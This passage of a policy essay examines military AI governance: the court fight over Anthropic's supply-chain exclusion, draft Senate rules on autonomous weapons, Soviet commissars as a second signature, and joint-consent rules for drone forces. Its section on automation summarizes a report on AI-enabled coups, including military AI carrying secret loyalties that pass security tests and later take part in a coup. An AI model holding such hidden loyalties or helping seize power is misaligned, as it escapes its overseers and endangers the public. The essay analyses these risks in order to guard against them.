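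The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot reach the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests can do so without the supplier controlling it remotely.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) considers this one more likely to succeed because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case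 Next?*, expects a rehearing. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request by early December.

### The memorandum's clause on suppliers

The presidential memorandum of June 5 that ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 also sets requirements for national security agencies' AI contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes the clause, which requires contracts to ensure that neither a company nor an enemy can "prevent use" of an AI system, shut it down, weaken it or make major changes to it.

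The clause covers what a supplier is able to do, so a promise never to use an off switch would not satisfy it. A supplier could presumably still update a model at the government's request. As a customer, the Pentagon has the same worry here that European buyers have about the F-35.

Claude already seems to meet much of this requirement, since Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. A model that runs on the supplier's own servers would be harder to bring into compliance, because the supplier could cut off the service at any time. It is also unclear whether a trained refusal counts as a capability to "prevent use". If it does, the clause would affect how companies train their models as well as how they deliver them.

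The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products. Yet the memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable", and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable.

### An independent check or an unelected veto

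The main argument for letting a supplier refuse is its independence. Unlike the officials who conduct senior review, Amodei does not work for Hegseth. A supplier also knows its model's weaknesses from training and testing it, and a ban agreed in advance takes no time away from a crew under attack.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if it means no harm. Amodei is unelected, and a later chief executive could drop his limits or add worse ones. The company also cannot see what its model is doing in the field.

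These objections are strong against an off switch or a phone call during an operation, but weaker against a ban the Pentagon knows about beforehand, because planners can buy a different model for the banned use. The remaining danger for troops comes from vague wording. For example, a unit could rely on a model to help defend its base, and its lawyers could discover during an attack that nobody agreed whether automatic fire at incoming drones counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Copying the defensive exemptions in Directive 3000.09 into the contract would remove most of that doubt.

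Another reason a supplier's refusal is a weak check is that the military needs only one willing supplier. When an attack needs two approvers, either can stop it, but if there are five suppliers, all five must refuse to prevent a dangerous use. If each independently refuses 70% of the time (an invented figure), all five refuse only 17% of the time. If fear of a supply-chain label cuts each company's rate to 40%, all five refuse 1% of the time.

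OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said in July that its Pentagon contracts also bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it punished Anthropic for requesting. The contracts may differ in ways that matter, and in February Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

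### What the Senate committee wrote

The complaint about unelected executives does not apply to limits set by Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the rules do not reflect opposition to the weapons. The table below lists the main provisions as Arms Control Today describes them, and its last column classifies them by the kind of control they would create.

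| Provision | What it would do | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Review process | Put the directive's existing review into law | Second consent, for a type of weapon |
| Nuclear weapons | Ban AI and autonomy from any decision to launch or detonate one | A human decision, but not a second one |
| Supervision | Let operators watch the system, with adequate data | Ability to intervene |
| Termination | Give people a way to intervene or end the operation | Ability to intervene |
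| Fail-safe mechanisms | Let a person take manual control | Ability to intervene |
| Human judgment | Require "appropriate levels" of it, as the directive does | Depends on the weapon |
| Targeting records | Keep the data and logic behind target selection | Evidence for later review |
| Incident repository | Collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Evidence for later review |

Only the review process requires a second consent, and it applies to the weapon long before an attack. No provision in the table would require a person to approve each target. A drone swarm could apparently comply if one operator watched it and could call it off.

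O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the amendment would block the removal of people from the "kill chain". That probably overstates its effect, because the draft requires that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved the target.

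The draft would still go further than the directive, which requires neither a human in the loop nor one on it. How much further depends on whether a weapon's abort control must keep working after launch, when jamming could cut the link. If the control only has to work at launch, a drone that hunts beyond radio contact could comply, but if it has to work until impact, the law would rule out many of the weapons the Pentagon most wants for jammed battlefields. Negotiators should settle this in the text, because otherwise the Pentagon will probably choose the looser reading.

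The nuclear provision would forbid an American version of Perimeter that launched by itself. It would not give anyone a veto over the president, and an AI warning system could still show him a false alarm.

The records could help investigators and crews. USS Vincennes had recorded the altitude of Iran Air 655, so investigators could show that the plane was climbing. Recording the "logic" of a machine-learning system is harder, since the software may produce a score without a readable reason. But the system could at least save the image, the score and the software version. A repository of near misses might have warned more Patriot crews in 2003 about the false missile tracks that some had already seen.

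Putting senior review into law would stop the Pentagon from abolishing it in a revised directive. But if Congress copies the whole process, it will also copy the waiver for urgent need. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

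### The rival bills

The committee's draft mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on June 8, and the Republican majority accepted the language. The draft also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's contribution would put the directive into law, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer note would effectively override the president's order to loosen it.

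Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, offered a separate bill, as did Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand. The committee's draft and the Coons-Reed bill are less specific about domestic surveillance, Anthropic's second limit, than the other Democratic proposals, so Slotkin's approach is stricter on that point. Unlike the committee's draft, Gillibrand's proposal would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

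Kelly voted against the defense bill even though it included his provision, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version in July, while the Senate's stalled the same month. Members were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. No final text seems to have come out by early December, so people outside the negotiations can't yet know which of the Senate's provisions will survive. The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach, extending the directive to mission planning, and a compromise could keep either idea, both or neither.

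Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total defense spending, rather than autonomous weapons, as the hardest dispute over the bill, followed by how Congress should respond to possible new attacks on Iran. If the bill fails to become law before this Congress ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again. Democrats, whose senators wrote much of the language on autonomous weapons, will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

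## Joint authority over whole forces, from Soviet commissars to AI

The limits that Congress and Anthropic sought in 2026 apply to weapons and the software inside them. Orders to an entire army can also require a second person's consent. Between 1918 and 1942, the Red Army required political commissars, on and off, to sign its commanders' orders.

### Two signatures in the Red Army

After the 1917 revolution, the Bolsheviks needed professional officers but distrusted the ones they could get. The Independent's *Political commissars get their marching orders* puts the number of former tsarist officers in the new army at up to 50,000. During the civil war, they made up 85% of front commanders (a front was a group of armies) and 82% of army commanders, according to a historian's calculation in *Commanders in the Red Army* on the hobby history site Pygmy Wars. A commander who changed sides might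 take thousands of soldiers with him.

The Red Army's founder, Leon Trotsky, set out the rules in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*. A commissar took part in all the commander's work, received the same reports and countersigned his orders. An order from a military council, the small committee that ran an army, was valid only if at least one commissar had signed it. The signature certified that an order had a military motive, not that it was tactically sound, and the commander alone answered for success in battle. A commissar who disliked a purely military order was supposed to report his objection upward and let the order proceed. He could hold up only orders he judged counterrevolutionary.

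This second consent was well designed in two ways. The commissar saw the same evidence as the commander and owed his position to the Communist Party, so the commander could not easily pressure him. Practice varied, though. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army’s Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* says that commissars could countermand orders and even remove officers. But Pygmy Wars' *Commissars* says that they normally left the fighting to the commander, and that many units had no political worker because too few reliable men were available.

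The Soviet leadership applied or dropped the rule depending on how far it trusted its officers. By 1923 Trotsky expected, in *The Red Army on a Peace Footing*, that one person would increasingly hold the posts of both commander and commissar. Commissars returned in 1937, while Stalin was purging the officer corps. In August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet dropped them again to restore "full unity of command" (*Commissars Converted into Political Deputies*, 1940). They came back in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion. Under their new instructions, in *Political Administration of the Red Army*, they were to strengthen the commander's authority and keep "rigid control" over whether he carried out the high command's orders.

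On October 9, 1942, the leadership ended the system for good. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) gives two reasons: officers had proved their loyalty in battle, which removed the basis for the old distrust, and keeping commissars could become "a drag" on running the troops. Political officers stayed on as the commanders' deputies. Time's *World Battlefronts No More Commissars* reported that officers no longer had to consult a political colleague before making a decision.

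### What divided command cost

The Independent calls the countersigning "impossibly clumsy", but it is hard to tell how many defeats it caused. Historians often point to Crimea in May 1942, where Lev Mekhlis, a senior political officer, interfered constantly with the front's commander, Dmitry Kozlov. German forces routed three Soviet armies there in less than two weeks. But Stalin had sent Mekhlis as his personal envoy to supervise the front, so the defeat is better evidence against overbearing supervisors than against countersigning. The Red Army fought better after October 1942, but it also had more experience and more tanks, and Stalin was listening to his generals more.

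Political scientist Caitlin Talmadge offers broader evidence in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their war in the 1980s. She argues that rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, centralize command and discourage units from talking to each other. These practices make a coup harder to organize, but they also make complex battles harder to fight. Iraq is her most useful case because the controls changed while the country and the ruler stayed the same. Later in the war, Saddam Hussein loosened the controls over some of his units, and those units fought much better.

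Talmadge's findings are good evidence that coup prevention can weaken an army, but only indirect evidence against requiring a second signature. The rulers in her cases used several measures at once, and some of them, such as centralizing command, concentrate authority. The harmful measures also affected everyday fighting, whereas a rule that covered only a few major decisions would not change training, promotion or communication between units.

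### Why automation changes the problem

A commissar added one more person who could refuse an order to an army in which thousands already could. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite KGB troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers often obey unlawful orders, but a plotter can't be sure they will. He also has to recruit officers to pass on his orders, and any of them may reveal the plot.

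Automated forces could remove this obstacle. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them, so that they no longer need human support.
- Developers could build in secret loyalties, for example in military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup.
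- A few officials or executives could have sole access to AI that is far better than people at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

To address these dangers, the report recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that one company's hidden instructions could not control all of it. It also recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that developers write these requirements into their specifications and government contracts. Auditors should check the systems for secret loyalties, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

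The danger depends on how much of the force is automated. People still load, launch and repair most small attack drones, and those people can refuse. Drones that destroy vehicles also can't guard ministers or run a television station. The argument becomes much stronger if robots can do the work of infantry and police, and nobody knows when they will be able to. But setting rules for such a force before it exists is easier than taking control away from someone who already has it.

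A government could apply the rule against control by a single person in two ways. The first is to cap the number of drones each commander controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing a capital would take 5,000 armed drones. If no commander may control more than 2,000, at least three have to join the plot. However, an offensive with 10,000 drones would then need five commanders to coordinate, and Talmadge's cases suggest that such barriers make armies fight less effectively. The second is to let one commander use up to 2,000 drones alone and require other people's consent for more. This would hinder the force less in war, because one commander could direct all of it once the others agreed.

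### Commands that might need several consents

Five kinds of command seem dangerous enough to need more than one person's consent. The times in the table are rough estimates for an army already at war.

| Command | What one person could do with it | Time usually available |
|---|---|---|
| Activating a large force | Seize a capital or start a war | Hours or days, except in a surprise attack |
| Widening the area or target types | Send a border force into a city, or add people to a list of vehicles | Hours |
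| Loosening the rules of engagement | Let weapons fire at anyone who comes close | Hours or days |
| Updating software | Change the behavior of every weapon at once | Days, but less for an urgent fix |
| Removing the consent rule | Take sole control of everything above | Weeks |

When the system checks a request to activate drones, it has to count those already active, or a plotter could activate three separate batches of 1,900. It also has to count active drones across commands, which requires a shared record that would be valuable to an enemy.

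Only changes that expand the permitted area or add target types need joint consent. One officer should be able to shrink the area or remove a target type immediately, for example after hearing of a ceasefire. That power needs a limit, since a traitor could use it to disable the whole force. One officer's restriction could lapse after a few hours unless someone else confirms it.

Rules of engagement for human troops depend on people interpreting them sensibly. Software applies the text or settings it receives, so a small change in wording, or in the confidence score at which a weapon may fire, can matter a great deal. The people who consent to a change should see test results of how the weapon behaves under the new rules.

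A software update is the easiest place to hide a secret loyalty, and approvers cannot find one by reading a summary. But delaying updates is also risky. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that military AI can get worse after deployment and fail in unfamiliar surroundings, as when a targeting model trained on forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. If engineers finish an update every week and review takes two days, the force will be without the latest version for two days in every seven. A rule could require joint consent only for changes to how weapons choose targets and whose orders they accept, and let a single engineering team change radio frequencies. This would work only if the radio software couldn't alter the rest of the system.

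An official who can switch off the consent requirement alone effectively holds every power it restricts. Removing the requirement should therefore take at least as many people as the most dangerous command on the list, plus a waiting period. A 30-day wait with notice to the legislature would disrupt a coup planned for the next day but hardly affect an honest reform.

### Why these commands can bear delay

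An army attacks far more often than it changes its overall orders. If it carried out 3,000 attacks and 20 force-level changes in a month, reviewing each attack for half an hour would take each approver 1,500 hours, while reviewing each force-level change for two hours would take 40 hours.

Delay also matters less when approval covers a whole force. If a force needs two days to move, charge and load its drones, a two-hour approval adds about 4%, and staff can often seek approval while the force prepares. A ship's captain with a missile two minutes away doesn't have that time. Force-level approval also doesn't depend on a link to each drone, because the headquarters that issue these orders usually have better communications than a drone near the front.

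Joint authorization is hardest to require during a surprise attack, when a country may have to activate thousands of defensive weapons within minutes. Exempting all defensive action would be dangerous, because someone planning a coup would probably call it defense against traitors. An exemption only for weapons that fire at missiles and aircraft would be safer because those weapons can't occupy a parliament, though they could still shoot down an airliner.

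### Orders settled before contact is lost

Some changes will become necessary after headquarters has lost contact with the force. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes settling them beforehand in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the medical advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

A commander would simulate possible situations with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people could follow each decision. The resulting directive would describe the system, the conditions it needs, the missions and risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the system would compare what it detects with the situations in the directive,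 act within the directive's limits and keep a record to send when contact returns. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the system intimately. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should generally understand every directive below them and accept ultimate responsibility.

Her proposal is more about responsibility than joint consent, but it could easily include a second signature. The signers could agree, for example, that if enemy armor crosses a river, the drones may search ten more kilometers for the next six hours. The directive would then allow the wider search without anyone having to approve it by radio.

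Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence from medicine that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because conditions change quickly and real cases rarely match the ones people discussed. She replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can be confined to a few functions and won't change its mind. That helps with one of her examples, a torpedo attacking one ship, but much less with a large force in a moving battle. Drafters may also be tempted to list so many situations that the directive permits almost anything, as loosely worded nuclear pre-delegation once did. Limits on area, time and target type should therefore hold even if the force meets a situation nobody listed, and the force should then keep to its last approved orders or withdraw.

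### Where a rule could sit in the new US command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could have such a consent rule from the beginning, because a new combatant command needs a law and Congress could put the rule in it. A November 30 memo that Vincent obtained describes a single four-star headquarters that would begin operating by October 1, 2027. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by December 31 and to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. However, according to the memo, if no legislation comes, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the headquarters might start work without any rule from Congress.

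The mission in the memo is mostly about building and sustaining uncrewed forces, so other commanders may still order the attacks. The new command is therefore a natural place to control software updates, but leaving that control to one person would be worrying because a single headquarters could supply every service. According to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, each service will also set up its own component command. An update for the Navy's drones could require approval from both the central headquarters and the Navy's component, ideally after separate tests, so that a hidden change would have to get past two groups of engineers.

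The commanders who fight should decide when a force is activated, where it operates and what its rules of engagement are. Their orders pass from the president through the defense secretary to the combatant commander, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises from outside that chain. A rule could require both the chairman's and the commander's consent before a force above a certain size moves. This would stop a rogue general but do little to restrain the president, who can dismiss both officers.

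Only someone outside the executive branch could do that. Any president would probably argue that giving congressional leaders a veto over operations abroad violates the commander in chief's authority. Congress has a better case at home, where the Posse Comitatus Act has limited the Army's role in law enforcement since 1878. A law could require the consent of leaders of both parties in Congress to activate a large armed autonomous force inside the United States, except for air and missile defense. Domestic activation is the use most relevant to a coup, and the requirement would barely constrain a war overseas.

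### Dead, divided or colluding key holders

An enemy could try to paralyze the force by killing the people whose consent it needs. Nuclear planners had the same fear of decapitation, but the damage here would be smaller because consent is required only for changes. A force that lost its key holders would continue under its existing orders. Accepting any three of five signatures, with named alternates, would also help. A lone survivor's emergency powers should cover only defense. If one person could take full control whenever the others were out of reach, a plotter could get it by arresting his colleagues or cutting their phone lines.

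Deadlock among key holders is more likely than decapitation. A breakthrough can make an approved area useless within hours, and key holders may disagree honestly or be settling a political score. Trotsky's rule is useful here because it separated disloyal orders from merely bad ones. Key holders could be allowed to refuse an order because it is unlawful or outside the agreed war aims, but not because they would have planned the battle differently. The distinction won't always be clear, but a higher authority can more easily overturn a refusal quickly if key holders have to cite a specific ground for it.

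Collusion is the most serious objection. If three of five key holders must agree, and each would independently join a coup with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least three would join is about 0.9%. If a leader replaces them with loyalists who would each join with a probability of 50%, that chance rises to 50%, and the rule gives no more protection than a single loyalist would. Five people are a poor substitute for the thousands of soldiers who could once refuse. The key holders' appointments would need protection, for example by giving them fixed terms and having different institutions choose them. An army could also keep people in physical tasks such as loading weapons, though it would lose some of the savings from automation.

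### Rivals who accept no such limit

Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments may resist limits on military AI that their rivals don't share, for fear of losing an advantage. This objection is strong against rules that slow each shot but weaker against joint authority over a whole force, because an enemy gains little from a two-hour delay in a decision that takes days to carry out. Software updates are the exception, since an enemy who changes its jamming every week benefits when they are slow.

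A government also has reasons to adopt such a rule whatever its rivals do. The rule protects it from hackers and from its own generals and suppliers, and the Bolsheviks imposed commissars for much the same reason while fighting for survival. But commissars protected the leaders from the officers, whereas Forethought's rule is meant to restrain the leaders as well. Rulers who are willing to make a general get a second signature may be much less willing to need one themselves. Their reluctance is probably a bigger obstacle than foreign competition, and a law is most likely to overcome it before the force is large enough to be worth seizing.
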